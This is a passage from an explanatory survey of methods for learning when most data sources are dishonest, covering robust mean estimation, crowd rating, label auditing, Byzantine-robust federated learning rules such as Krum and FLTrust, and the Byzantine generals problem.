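Wedges can have unequal shares, and a few large shares would weaken this argument. The full proof shows that candidates at least ε apart cannot divide the curve too unevenly.

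The list cannot be much shorter in the worst case. The adversary can make half of all the data follow a bell curve centred at zero. A second bell curve, containing a fraction α of the data, could be centred 2ε away from zero along one coordinate. Because α is well below one half, the first curve already covers all of the second except a sliver far out in one tail. The adversary adds enough points to cover that sliver, which makes the second curve's centre a possible mean.

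Each sliver takes up at most exp(−log²(1/2α)/(8ε²)) of the data, so the other half of the dataset has room for a very large number of them, each along a different coordinate. Any two of these possible means are more than 2ε apart, so no candidate can be within ε of both. With enough dimensions, the list therefore needs at least exp(c log²(1/α)/ε²) entries for some constant c, which matches the upper limit except for the constant. The proof covers errors below ½√log(1/2α), which is about 0.42 when a quarter of the data are honest.

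### How many trusted points the list saves

Chen and colleagues show that about log L/ε² trusted points are enough to choose from a list of L candidates with an error of order ε. Even a very long list does not require many trusted points, because log L is only log²(1/α)/ε², up to a constant. Without the untrusted data, the learner would have to average about d/ε² trusted points, where d is the number of dimensions, to reach the same accuracy.

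With all constants set to 1, the formulas give:

| Honest fraction α | Error ε | Candidates on the list | Trusted points needed with the list | Trusted points needed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 7 | 2 | d |
| 25% | 0.5 | 2,200 | 31 | 4d |
| 25% | 0.25 | 23 trillion | 492 | 16d |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.6 billion | 85 | 4d |

When a quarter of the data are honest, estimating an average in 10,000 dimensions with an error of 0.5 takes 31 trusted points if the untrusted data are also used, and 40,000 if they are not. Without the untrusted data, the number of trusted points needed is 4d, where d is the number of dimensions. With seven dimensions or fewer, 4d is less than 31, so using the untrusted data doesn't reduce the number of trusted points needed.

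These numbers show how the quantities grow, but the real values could be very different. If the constant in the exponent were 2 instead of 1, the list in the second row would have nearly 5 million candidates, while the number of trusted points would only double, to about 61.

Halving the error requires 16 times as many trusted points with the list, but only four times as many without it. In the third row, the list therefore helps only above about 30 dimensions.

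Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs far more untrusted data, at least d^(O(log L)) + exp(L) points. For 2,200 candidates, exp(L) has more than 900 digits. The running time has a similar first term and a second that is exponential in roughly a power of L. The algorithm is efficient only in the sense that, for a fixed α and ε, the data and running time it needs grow as a power of the number of dimensions. That power is large enough that, with 1,000 dimensions and the constant again set to 1, the first term alone is about 10²³.

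Most of the algorithm's computation is an exhaustive search. The algorithm first uses averages of products of many coordinates to find a smaller space that nearly contains the honest mean, then tries every point on a fine grid within that space. The number of dimensions of this space does not depend on d, but it can still be very large.

The result proves that a small amount of trusted data can in principle be enough in any number of dimensions, but nobody could run this algorithm on the example in the table. Charikar and colleagues' method needs only about d/α untrusted points and runs in polynomial time, but its error is larger.

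### What the honest data must look like

These methods assume nothing about the false points, so their guarantees depend on assumptions about the honest ones. The weakest of these assumptions is a limit on the variance, and without it even a large honest majority is not enough. Suppose 90% of the reports are 0 and 10% are some large number v. The honest average is 0.1v if every report is honest, and 0 if the reports of v are false. A learner that knows only that at least 90% of the reports are honest cannot tell these cases apart, so any estimate is off by at least 0.05v in one of them. A limit of σ² on the honest variance allows the first case only if v is at most about 3.3σ. Without a limit, v and the error can be arbitrarily large.

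The learner also needs a lower bound on the fraction of honest points. If it assumes 25% but only 15% are honest, it may discard the honest group as too small. Assuming too low a fraction is safer, but makes the list longer and the guaranteed error larger.

Trusted points must come from the same source as the honest ones. Suppose a company has its own staff check a sample of ratings, and the staff's tastes differ from those of honest customers. The company may then use these trusted ratings to choose a candidate close to the staff's average, even if the customers' average is also on the list.

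Limits on the spread of the data help more with some problems than with others. Charikar and colleagues' general method also applies to linear classification, which separates two classes with a straight boundary, but its guarantee there is so weak that even a classifier that ignores its input meets it.

Chen and colleagues assume the learner knows that the honest points follow a bell curve whose variance is exactly 1 in every direction, which is a much stronger assumption than a limit on the variance. Charikar and colleagues prove a lower bound for a learner who knows only that the variance is at most 1. In that case, the adversary can add points so that all the data together follow one bell curve centred at zero. If a quarter of the data are honest, the honest points could then follow a slightly flattened bell curve centred anywhere within about 0.9 of zero.

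In d dimensions, the number of well-separated centres in that region grows exponentially with d. Even a list of 2^(d−1) candidates has at least a 50% chance of missing the honest mean by 0.22 or more. The reduction from trusted points to lists then implies that a learner needs at least about d/2 trusted points to get an error below 0.22, or 5,000 points in 10,000 dimensions. If the learner knows that the variance is exactly 1, it can rule out the flattened curves. Chen and colleagues' formula then gives about 1,200 trusted points for an error of 0.2 in any number of dimensions.

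## Picking the best items from a mostly dishonest crowd of raters

A learner can directly compare any two reports when every contributor reports on the same quantity, but raters in a crowd usually report on different things. If two people each rate 100 randomly chosen products out of a million, the chance that they rate even one product in common is about 1%. To find the honest group, the learner therefore has to link raters who have almost never judged the same item.

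Steinhardt and colleagues study a manager who wants to pick the best fraction β of a large collection of items, such as the top 10% of a million essays. Each rater scores some randomly chosen items on a scale from 0 to 1, but only a fraction α of the raters are reliable. The manager can also rate a few items personally.

Reliable raters make independent errors, and if the manager would rate one item well above another, each of them would too, on average. They can still be harsher than the manager or often wrong about individual items, so the manager's own judgement defines which items are best. The other raters may do anything, including basing their ratings on all the earlier ones.

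### Filling in the missing ratings

The ratings form a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item, and most of its cells are empty. The algorithm builds another table of the same size with every cell filled, where each row is a guess at one rater's favourite items. Entries lie between 0 and 1, and each row adds up to at most βm, where m is the number of items and βm is the number the manager wants to pick. Among all such tables, the algorithm looks for the one that puts the most weight on items the raters scored highly.

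Without a further constraint, each row would depend only on that rater's own scores, and the algorithm could not guess the rater's opinion of an unseen item. The algorithm therefore limits the table's nuclear norm, which makes the rows share patterns. The nuclear norm is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure the strength of each independent pattern. For a block of raters with identical favourites, it is the square root of the number of cells they mark. If several such groups have no favourites in common, their norms add up.

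Suppose there are a million raters and a million items, and α and β are both 25%. The 250,000 reliable raters share 250,000 favourites, which gives a norm of 250,000. Four such groups with separate favourites have a norm of 1 million. If every rater instead had a random set of favourites, the norm would be about 370 million. To pick items whose average quality is within about 0.2 of the best possible, the algorithm limits the norm to 10 million. This limit allows every large group of like-minded raters to have its own favourites but does not allow a million separate opinions, so it removes most of the random error in individual ratings. Steinhardt and colleagues do not know whether the limit has to be ten times the norm of the four groups, or whether a better proof would allow a tighter one.

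Adversaries can influence the reliable raters' rows only by using up part of this shared allowance. The proof shows that, with enough ratings per rater, extra allowance improves the table's fit to the ratings very little, so losing some of it to adversaries barely changes the reliable raters' rows.

The cap on favourites in each row stops a different attack, in which small groups of dishonest raters give top scores to many items. Suppose 1,000 raters each score all of 1,000 items, and 400 reliable raters agree on the best 100. Their block has 40,000 high scores and a norm of 200. The other 600 raters split into five groups of 120, and the members of each group give top scores to the same random 500 items. Each group's block has 60,000 high scores and a norm of 245. Without the cap, the algorithm would gain 245 high scores per unit of norm from a dishonest block and only 200 from the honest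 one, so it would use up its norm allowance on the dishonest blocks first. If each row can mark only 100 favourites, a dishonest block shrinks to 12,000 high scores with a norm of 110. The algorithm then gains only 110 high scores per unit of norm from it, so it picks the honest block first.

### Why the manager has to rate some items

The completed table can show which groups of raters agree, but not which group is honest, because adversaries can copy the honest raters' pattern of ratings and apply it to different items. With α at 25%, the adversaries can form three such groups, each favouring a different quarter of the essays. A rule that uses only the crowd's ratings can do no better than pick one of the four groups at random, so it will be wrong three times out of four.

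The manager breaks the tie by rating randomly chosen essays after everyone else has finished. For each row of the completed table, the algorithm adds up the manager's ratings of that row's favourites. It keeps the fraction α of rows with the highest totals and averages those rows, which gives each item a score between 0 and 1. It then draws a set of items at random, using the scores as probabilities, and draws again if the set is clearly worse, judging by the manager's ratings, than the average it came from.

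The algorithm can keep rows from unreliable raters. An adversary does no harm if the manager also likes the adversary's favourite items. The proof only requires that enough good rows exist, and the reliable raters supply them.

The manager needs few ratings because only large groups compete. A randomly chosen item is among a given row's favourites with probability β, so about βk of the manager's k ratings help to judge that row. The average of N noisy ratings is typically off by about 1/√N, so detecting a quality difference of ε takes about 1/ε² useful ratings, or 1/(βε²) ratings in total.

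### What the guarantee costs

With 99% probability, the chosen items have an average quality at most ε below that of the true best set, provided that everyone supplies enough ratings. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with as many items as raters, the requirements are

manager: 1/(βε²) ratings

each rater: 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings.

| Reliable raters (α) | Share of items wanted (β) | Loss of quality allowed (ε) | Manager's ratings | Ratings per rater | Ratings per rater, if a hoped-for bound holds |
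|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 0.2 | 50 | 20,000 | 60 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 3.7 million | 1,000 |

None of these numbers grows with the size of the crowd. To pick the better half of the essays, the manager needs 50 ratings, or about 160 if the logarithm is included, whether there are a million essays or a billion. Steinhardt and colleagues show that when α is no larger than β, as in the first row, no method could work with far fewer ratings.

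The raters' share of the work is much less realistic. At one rating a minute for eight hours a day, a rater would need six weeks for 20,000 ratings and 21 years for 3.7 million. If there are fewer than 20,000 items, the formula in the first row gives more ratings per rater than there are items. Halving ε multiplies each rater's work by 16, and halving α multiplies it by eight.

Noisy raters weaken the guarantee. Suppose the manager rates each item "good" or "bad", and each reliable rater agrees with the manager only 60% of the time. The guaranteed limit on lost quality is then three times as large as for raters who match the manager on average. Restoring the original guarantee takes 81 times as many ratings from each rater and nine times as many from the manager.

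The theorem shows that the manager can succeed despite a dishonest majority, but it does not give a practical way to run a crowd. Steinhardt and colleagues suspect that much of the work required of raters comes from their method or their analysis of it. The last column of the table uses the formula log(1/α)/(min(α, β)ε²), which they say is tempting to hope for by analogy with results on finding communities in networks. If a method achieved it, raters could finish their work in an hour or a few days.

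### Many more raters with a few ratings each

Meister and Valiant need only a handful of ratings from each rater, but they use a far larger crowd. Suppose every item is either good or bad, each rater judges two random items, and 30% of the raters are honest and never wrong. Any pair of items has four possible verdicts, so at least one verdict must come from 25% or fewer of the raters who judged that pair. Any such verdict must be false, because at least 30% of those raters give the true one.

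The data therefore rule out at least one combination of qualities for each pair of items. Together, these constraints leave only a few substantially different answers for the whole collection. For example, if the data showed that every pair of items had the same quality, all the items would be good or all would be bad, and one trusted rating would show which.

When only 25% of the raters are honest, the adversaries can split equally among the three false verdicts. Each verdict then gets 25% of the raters whatever the truth is, so the ratings contain no information about which verdict is true. In general, if each rater judges r items and honest raters err with probability p, learning requires an honest fraction greater than 1/(2 − 2p)^r. With ten ratings each, the threshold is one in 1,024 if honest raters are never wrong, and one in 357 if they are wrong 10% of the time.

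If each rater judges r items, the crowd has to be larger than the number of items raised to the power r. For 1,000 items, that means over a million raters if each judges two items, and over 10³⁰ if each judges ten. The number of trusted ratings needed does not depend on the number of items, but it can be large. If each rater judges ten items and 10% of the final answers are allowed to be wrong, the formula for the paper's fast algorithm gives about 10 million trusted ratings, ignoring constants and logarithms. A much slower method needs only a few hundred.

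### Asking an expert where the labellers disagree

A learner building a rule for classifying new cases can choose which examples to send to the crowd, and can send the same example to several people. In *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017) assume that a fraction α of labellers are always right and the rest may answer in any way. They also let the learner ask an expert for the correct label of an example, which they call a golden query.

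Golden queries are most useful on examples that divide the crowd. Suppose 40 of 100 labellers are perfect. A false label can get at most 60 votes, so any label with more than 60 is correct. To leave a margin for error, the learner might accept only labels with more than 70 votes. If neither label gets that many, it asks the expert and stops using everyone who was wrong. This removes at least 30 labellers but none of the perfect ones, who now make up 40 of at most 70, so the majority is right from then on.

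The adversaries can avoid removal only by letting the correct label win. When fewer labellers are perfect, the learner may have to repeat the test, but it never needs more than 2/α golden queries, where α is the fraction of labellers who are perfect. If one labeller in ten is perfect, 20 golden queries are enough, however many examples there are.

Once most labellers are honest, the learner could collect many votes on every example. But larger datasets would need more votes per example, because more examples give more chances for a majority to be wrong. Awasthi and colleagues avoid this by training three classifiers and taking their majority vote. They train the first on a small sample with carefully checked labels, the second on a sample in which the first gets half the examples wrong, and the third on examples where the first two disagree. If each has an error of 5% on its own kind of sample,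 the majority vote is wrong at most 0.73% of the time.

To find the first classifier's mistakes using few answers, the learner asks one labeller at a time about an example and stops as soon as most of the answers so far agree with the classifier. If 70% of the labellers are perfect, an example the classifier gets right takes at most 2.5 answers on average.

Few real labellers are always right. Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, let honest labellers err with probability up to p on any example, so each golden query may remove some honest labellers too. The proof guarantees only that a query removes about α/8 of all labellers. If honest labellers err more often than that, their share of the crowd could fall. Zeng and Shen therefore require p to be below α/16, which is 2.5% when 40% of the labellers are honest and 1.25% when 20% are.

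Even careful people often disagree more than that on matters of judgement. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 items from a dataset on hate speech in TikTok comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous.

The assumption that honest raters err independently is also weak. Zeng and Shen cite a survey in which over 60% of respondents wrongly said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Using this question as a golden query would remove most of the crowd, including many people who answer other questions well.

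If even the good labellers make some mistakes and there is no expert, the learner again needs most labellers to be good. Awasthi and colleagues show how to find the good labellers by comparing answers. Two labellers who are each wrong at most 5% of the time disagree on at most 10% of examples, while one of these labellers and one who is wrong at least 20% of the time disagree on at least 15%. The learner can therefore sort labellers into groups that mostly agree, but it can identify the largest group as the good one only if good labellers are in the majority.

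Zeng and Shen also reduce the number of labels needed by asking the crowd to compare examples. A labeller who is unsure whether a patient needs intensive care may still be able to say which of two patients is sicker. Once the learner has put a million patients in order, it needs labels for only about 20 of them to find the point where the answer changes. The comparisons need their own golden queries, because adversaries can lie when comparing too.

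### Auditing a crowd's labels

Many projects still judge raters by how often they agree with one another. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinion on Reddit, collected eight labels for each post and flagged workers who agreed with the majority of the other seven on fewer than 25% of posts. This catches careless workers when most of the crowd is honest, but if five of the eight colluded, the check could flag the honest workers and keep the colluders.

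An expert who checks a random sample avoids this problem, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If the 120 items in the hate speech study were a simple random sample, agreement on the full dataset could be from about 81% to 93%.

In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of checks needed for a precise estimate. They group the labels, for example by recorded species and camera, and use the checks so far to predict each group's error rate. The auditor then samples more from large groups whose error rate is uncertain, and weights each result to correct for the uneven sampling. Poor predictions increase the number of checks needed but do not bias the estimate.

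On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, the method typically needed 603 expert checks to find the error rate to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee. On CIFAR-10N, a set of photographs labelled by crowd workers, it needed 790. The guarantee assumes that the expert is right, but it holds for any pattern of false labels, because the labels are already fixed when the auditor samples them at random.

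The auditor can also focus on the errors that matter most. In Kenya, correcting the submitted labels lowered the biodiversity score from 8.16 to 4.94. Landowners can receive payments based on such scores. Recording a cow as a lion raises the score far more than confusing two common antelopes, so a dishonest contributor could gain a lot from a few well-chosen false labels even if the overall error rate stayed low.

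Checking 603 records reveals how many of the other 32,800 are wrong, but not which ones. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, try to catch individual errors as an AI system labels data or makes other decisions. Each decision comes with a confidence score. An expert reviews every decision that scores below a threshold and a random sample of the rest, say 5%.

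Suppose the aim is to let only 10% of errors escape. The threshold rises sharply when a spot check finds an error, because that error stands for about 20 others with high scores, and falls slightly when a routine review finds one. The rises and falls balance when about 10% of errors escape. With a suitable step size, the expected share of errors that escape is within four percentage points of the target after 1,000 errors, even if an adversary chooses the errors based on earlier reviews.

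The expert's workload depends on how well the confidence scores predict which decisions are wrong. If they don't predict this atall, the expert has to review about 90% of the decisions to catch 90% of the errors. The manager in Steinhardt and colleagues' paper can stop after a fixed number of ratings because the manager only uses them to choose among a few large groups. An expert who has to find individual errors has more work as the dataset grows.

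When correct answers are easy to recognise, the crowd can check them itself. In *Supervised Distributed Computing* (Augustine, Hillebrandt and colleagues, 2026), a reliable supervisor assigns both computing tasks and the checking of results to the same pool of workers. If honest workers can verify a result with little computation, the system can tolerate any fixed share of adversaries below 100%, and honest workers do little more than one computation per task. This approach doesn't suit essay ratings as well, because checking a rating usually means reading the essay again.

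Companies that pay people to label data often mix in golden questions, whose answers they already know. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that golden questions should have clear answers and look like ordinary questions. They tested this with 90 annotators who compared answers written by language models. Ordinary-looking golden questions separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones better than obvious checks such as "Please select the first option".

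This advice conflicts with Awasthi and colleagues' strategy of testing people on the examples that divide them. Their strategy assumes that every example has a correct label. When people judge which of two answers is better, an even split may reflect honest differences in taste, and a test on that question would penalise half of the honest annotators. But an adversary can pass a test made up of clear questions by answering them truthfully, and lie only where the right answer is debatable.

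Annotators who only want to save effort also weaken the test. Liu and colleagues assume that annotators earn a bonus for passing and choose how hard to work. If effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging an annotator would fall exponentially with the number of golden questions. But annotators who know the rules will work just hard enough to pass, which keeps them close to the pass mark, where the test is least reliable. Increasing the golden questions from 25 to 100 then reduces the variance of the result only by a factor of about 2.4.

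## Training a shared model when most participants are hostile

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stay on many separate devices. Contributors send changes to the model, and these changes are harder to check than ratings. An expert can check a rating by looking at the item, but no single number in a model change is right or wrong by itself. *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks* (2026), an article from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), gives the example of a small hospital that has too few records to train a useful model and is not allowed to pool them with other hospitals.

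Training takes place in rounds. The server sends the current model to the devices, and each device trains its copy for a few steps on its own data. Each device then sends back an update listing how much each parameter changed. The server combines the updates, usually by taking an average that gives more weight to devices with more data, and applies the result to the shared model.

As with the painting valuations, a single false report can move the average anywhere. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove that one hostile device can do the same to any weighted sum with fixed weights, unless its own weight is zero. The device may be a phone that an attacker has taken over, or one of many Sybil identities. Computer scientists call a participant "Byzantine" if it may behave in any way.

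### Two rules that need an honest majority

The server can instead take the median of each parameter, which has a breakdown point of one half and so needs an honest majority.

Blanchard and colleagues propose another rule, Krum, which picks one device's whole update. Suppose there are n devices, at most b of them hostile. For each update, the server finds the n − b − 2 other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances to them. It then applies the update with the lowest total.

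Krum ignores the most distant updates because two attackers could otherwise work together. Suppose six honest devices send values near 0, one attacker sends 7,000, and another sends 1,000, the average of all eight values. The 1,000 then has the smallest total squared distance to the other values, so a rule that counted every distance would choose it. Krum scores each value by adding up its squared distances to only its four nearest neighbours. An honest value has five others close by, so its score is near zero, while 1,000 scores about 4 million.

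Krum's guarantee requires n to be greater than 2b + 2, so 100 devices can include at most 48 hostile ones. The honest devices must also estimate the gradient precisely, meaning how the model's error changes with each parameter. With 20 hostile devices out of 100, the true gradient must be about 36 times as long as the typical error in one device's estimate. A device can reduce the error in its estimate by using more examples, but a 36-fold reduction takes about 1,300 times as many. The gradient also shrinks as the model approaches its best, so the condition becomes harder to meet during training.

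Every other rule that uses only the updates also needs an honest majority. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) prove that a rule can keep the error within a fixed multiple of the spread of the honest updates only if n > 2b, where n is the number of devices and b is the number of hostile ones. Even then, the squared error can be b/(n − 2b) times the variance of the honest updates. With 100 devices, that is a third of the variance if 20 are hostile, twice the variance if 40 are, and 24.5 times if 49 are.

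To see why, suppose 60 devices send 0 and 40 send 1. If the 60 are the honest ones, they all agree, so the rule has to return 0. But the honest devices could be the 40 that sent 1 and 20 of those that sent 0. Their average is then 0.67 and their variance is 0.22, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.44, which is twice the variance.

Other rules have the same limit. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) uses a multi-dimensional version of the median, which requires slightly more than half of the machines to be honest. Many practitioners prefer MultiKrum, which averages the several updates with the lowest Krum scores. Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, and their proof also assumes an honest majority.

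An honest majority may not be enough in practice. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to recognise handwritten digits using 100 devices, 20 of them hostile. An attack designed against Krum raised Krum's error rate from 10% to 91%, which is no better than guessing. The median's error rate rose from 6% to as much as 90%. In these tests, about half of each device's images showed the same digit, so honest updates differed widely and hostile ones could resemble them. When every device had a similar mix of digits, the median's error rate never exceeded 13%, but Krum still failed.

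### Scoring updates against a trusted one

FLTrust gives the server a small trusted dataset, usually 100 examples. A company that makes a phone keyboard, for example, could collect them by asking its employees to type on it. In each round, the server trains its own copy of the model on these examples, which gives it a trusted update to compare with the participants' updates.

The server then calculates the cosine similarity between its own update and each device's. This is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. The device's trust score is this similarity, with negative values set to zero. The server also rescales every device's update to the length of its own, so that no device gains influence by sending huge numbers. Finally, it averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

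Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's own update is (2, 0), which has length 2. Devices A and B are honest, and C is hostile:

| Device | Update | Length | Cosine similarity | Rescaled update | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.6 |
| B | (4, −3) | 5 | 0.8 | (1.6, −1.2) | 0.8 |
| C | (−300, 400) | 500 | −0.6 | (−1.2, 1.6) | 0 |

The weighted average is (1.43, 0). A plain average would have been about (−98, 134).

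C can do more harm by sending an update that points partly in the same direction as the server's. If it sends (3, −4), it gets a trust score of 0.6 and moves the result to (1.36, −0.48). If 98 hostile devices all send this update, the result is (1.21, −1.56). FLTrust stops attackers from reversing the direction of the server's update, but a hostile majority can still push the model sideways.

Both safeguards matter. In the digit test, when Cao and colleagues kept the negative scores, the error rate was 28% even without an attack. When they left out the rescaling, one attack raised the error rate to 94%.

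### How many hostile devices FLTrust tolerated

Under existing attacks on the digit model, FLTrust with 90% of devices hostile was about as accurate as plain averaging with no hostile devices. Krum failed when 10% of devices were hostile, and the median failed when 40% were.

Cao and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against FLTrust, in which the attacker knows every device's update and the server's. FLTrust withstood this attack with about 60% of devices hostile on three of the six datasets tested, but with only about 40% hostile on the other three. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

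FLTrust also depends on how well the trusted examples represent the task. Cao and colleagues tested this by filling more and more of the trusted set with a single class, such as one digit. CIFAR-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes, so guessing gives an error rate of 90% in both tests.

| Share of trusted set from one class | Digits: error with no attack | Digits: error under worst attack | CIFAR-10: error with no attack | CIFAR-10: error under worst attack |
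|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A moderate bias did little harm, but a strong one could ruin the model even when every device was honest. Only 20% of the devices were hostile in the attacks in this table, so it does not show how much bias FLTrust could tolerate if most were hostile.

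### What the untrusted devices add

A server with trusted data could ignore the devices and train on that data alone. In the digit test, a model trained only on the 100 trusted images had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust without an attack and 6% under the worst attack. Using the devices' updates therefore removed about three quarters of the errors.

In that comparison, 80 honest devices held about 48,000 images. With 90% of devices hostile, the ten honest ones still held about 6,000, 60 times as many as the server. The server's 100 images are too few to learn to read digits well, but they can be enough to tell whether an update points in roughly the right direction. Trusted points similarly helped in choosing between candidate averages.

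Cao and colleagues' theorem limits the distance between the final model and the best one for any number of hostile devices. Because the limit holds even when all the devices are hostile, the theorem does not show that the devices help. Halving this limit takes roughly four times as many trusted examples. The proof assumes that the trusted examples and all the devices' data come from the same source, and that the error has a single minimum, which is generally untrue of neural networks.

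### Testing each update on the trusted examples

An update can point in a similar direction to the server's without improving the model. In *Trial and Trust*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) propose BANT, a method in which the server tries out each update and measures how much it reduces the error on the trusted examples. For that round, the server ignores any update that doesn't reduce the error. It weights the others by how much they help and by each device's record in earlier rounds, so an honest device does not lose all its influence after one unlucky batch of data.

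BANT's guarantee requires only one honest participant. Molodtsov and colleagues count the server as one, so this condition can hold even if every other device is hostile. In that case, though, the hostile devices add nothing useful to the trusted data.

The guarantee also requires the honest devices' data to be similar enough that their gradients stay close to the overall gradient, and the error to have a simple bowl-like shape (convexity). If one participant in 100 is honest, the proof allows for training to take about 100 times as many rounds as usual. Some error may remain however long training lasts, partly because the honest devices' data differ and partly because the trusted set is limited in size.

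A variant, AutoBANT, searches for the mix of updates that most reduces error on the trusted examples. Its proof doesn't assume convexity and avoids the 100-fold slowdown, but MBZUAI describes the method as less stable in practice.

Molodtsov and colleagues tested the methods on heart recordings from five hospitals, using 100 trusted recordings from a separate public collection. They scored how well each model detected an irregular heartbeat on a scale where 1 is perfect, combining the share of cases it detected with the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared. When four of the five hospitals sent a reversed version of the honest update, BANT scored 0.95 and FLTrust 0.06. BANT did less well on F1, which gives more weight to false alarms when a condition is rare. Its score fell from 0.83 without an attack to 0.68.

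FLTrust also failed under another attack with only two hostile hospitals, a much worse result than Cao and colleagues' findings suggest. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute this to a reliance on an honest majority, but FLTrust's rule doesn't require one. The public recordings may have differed too much from the hospitals' own for FLTrust's comparison of directions to work, although BANT worked despite the same mismatch.

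None of the five attacks tested was designed specifically against BANT. An attacker who could guess what the trusted examples looked like might send updates that improve the model on those examples and damage it elsewhere.

### Correcting updates instead of dropping them

FLTrust discards an update that points away from the server's, even if it came from an honest device with unusual data. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BR-DRAG, which is meant to keep some of the information in such updates. It rescales each update as FLTrust does, then replaces part of it with the server's update. The share it replaces is c × (1 − cosine similarity between the two updates), where c is a setting between 0 and 1.

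The paper's experiments use c = 0.5. In the earlier example, the server would then replace 20% of A's update, 10% of B's and 80% of C's. C's hostile update becomes (1.36, 0.32), and the average of all three is (1.45, 0.17). With this setting, whatever the attacker sends, every corrected update moves at least half the length of the server's own update in the server's direction, and at most 0.65 times that length sideways.

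Xiao and colleagues state that BR-DRAG can handle any proportion of hostile devices, but their theorem requires honest updates to agree with the server's direction on average and not to differ too much from the server's update in length. Training has to take smaller steps as the honest share falls. The right value of c depends on how many devices are hostile and what they send, which the server doesn't know. The simpler version of the theorem also applies only if the hostile updates point away from the server's on average. If hostile updates partly agree with the server's, as C's update of (3, −4) did, the condition is more complicated.

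In tests with 40 devices, 30% of which sent reversed updates, BR-DRAG was 13.4 percentage points more accurate than FLTrust in one setting and 9.8 in another. When 60% of devices were hostile, it still learned under three kinds of attack. With 5% of its trusted data corrupted, it was about as accurate as FLTrust with clean trusted data.

These tests used 3,000 trusted images, 30 times FLTrust's usual number. Xiao and colleagues compared BR-DRAG with four other federated methods, but not with a model trained on the 3,000 images alone, so the results don't show how much the devices improved the model when most of them were hostile.

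### Reaching agreement without a trusted server

FLTrust, BANT and BR-DRAG all need a server that every honest device trusts. Without one, the participants have to coordinate by messaging each other, and a hostile participant can tell others different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a commanding general sending an order to lieutenants, when the commander and some of the lieutenants may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

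Three generals cannot do this if one is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 reports having received "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who received "retreat" has to retreat. So if the commander is the traitor and sends different orders, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

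Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order they received. Each then has three reports, counting their own order, and follows the majority. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants have the same set of reports and reach the same decision. In general, tolerating m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so a group of 100 can tolerate 33.

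Lamport and colleagues show that unforgeable signatures on messages remove this limit and allow the generals to agree with any number of traitors. Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order, and a commander who signs two different orders leaves proof of it.

But loyal lieutenants can still agree on a bad order, because they will all obey a traitorous commander who sends everyone the same one. Similarly, signatures can ensure that everyone sees the same ratings, but they don't make a dishonest majority's ratings accurate. Augustine, Chatterjee and colleagues note in *Distributed Download from an External Data Source in Byzantine Majority Settings* (2025) that participants cannot reach a decision that depends on everyone's inputs once half of them are hostile, even if everyone hears every message.

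### When participants can look up the truth

Augustine and colleagues study a model in which participants, called peers, can also query a reliable source. The peers all want a copy of a file, and the source will correctly report any single bit of it. Each query costs money, as when a computer network pays an outside service for stock prices. A peer can always get a correct copy by reading the whole file from the source, however many others are lying, so the share of hostile peers affects only the cost.

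Suppose a million peers want a file of a million bits, and 10% of the peers are honest. They divide the file into 200 blocks of 5,000 bits. Each honest peer reads one block at random and sends a copy to everyone else. About 500 honest peers read each block, so a peer can safely ignore any version of a block that fewer than 250 others sent. With a million peers, at most 4,000 versions in total can have 250 or more senders.

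When several versions of a block remain, the peer queries a bit where two of them differ and rules out at least one. Settling every block takes at most 3,800 of these queries, so each peer makes at most 8,800 queries in total instead of a million. As in semi-verified learning, the learner gets a short list from untrusted reports and uses a little trusted information to pick the right entry.

A slower method with more rounds of messages needs fewer queries. For n bits and k peers, of which a fraction α are honest, each peer makes on the order of n log n/(αk) queries. Ignoring constants, that is a few hundred queries per peer in the example, compared with one if every peer were known to be honest. Halving the honest share doubles the number of queries, with no sudden jump when honest peers become a minority.

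These savings depend on random choices and on having time to check disputed bits. Without randomness, the number of queries each peer needs is proportional to the file's length times the hostile share, however many peers there are. If the peers can exchange messages only once, with no queries afterwards, an adversary who controls just under half of them can make the method fail about 16% of the time, even if each peer reads all but one bit.

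## Recommending news when fake accounts outnumber real voters

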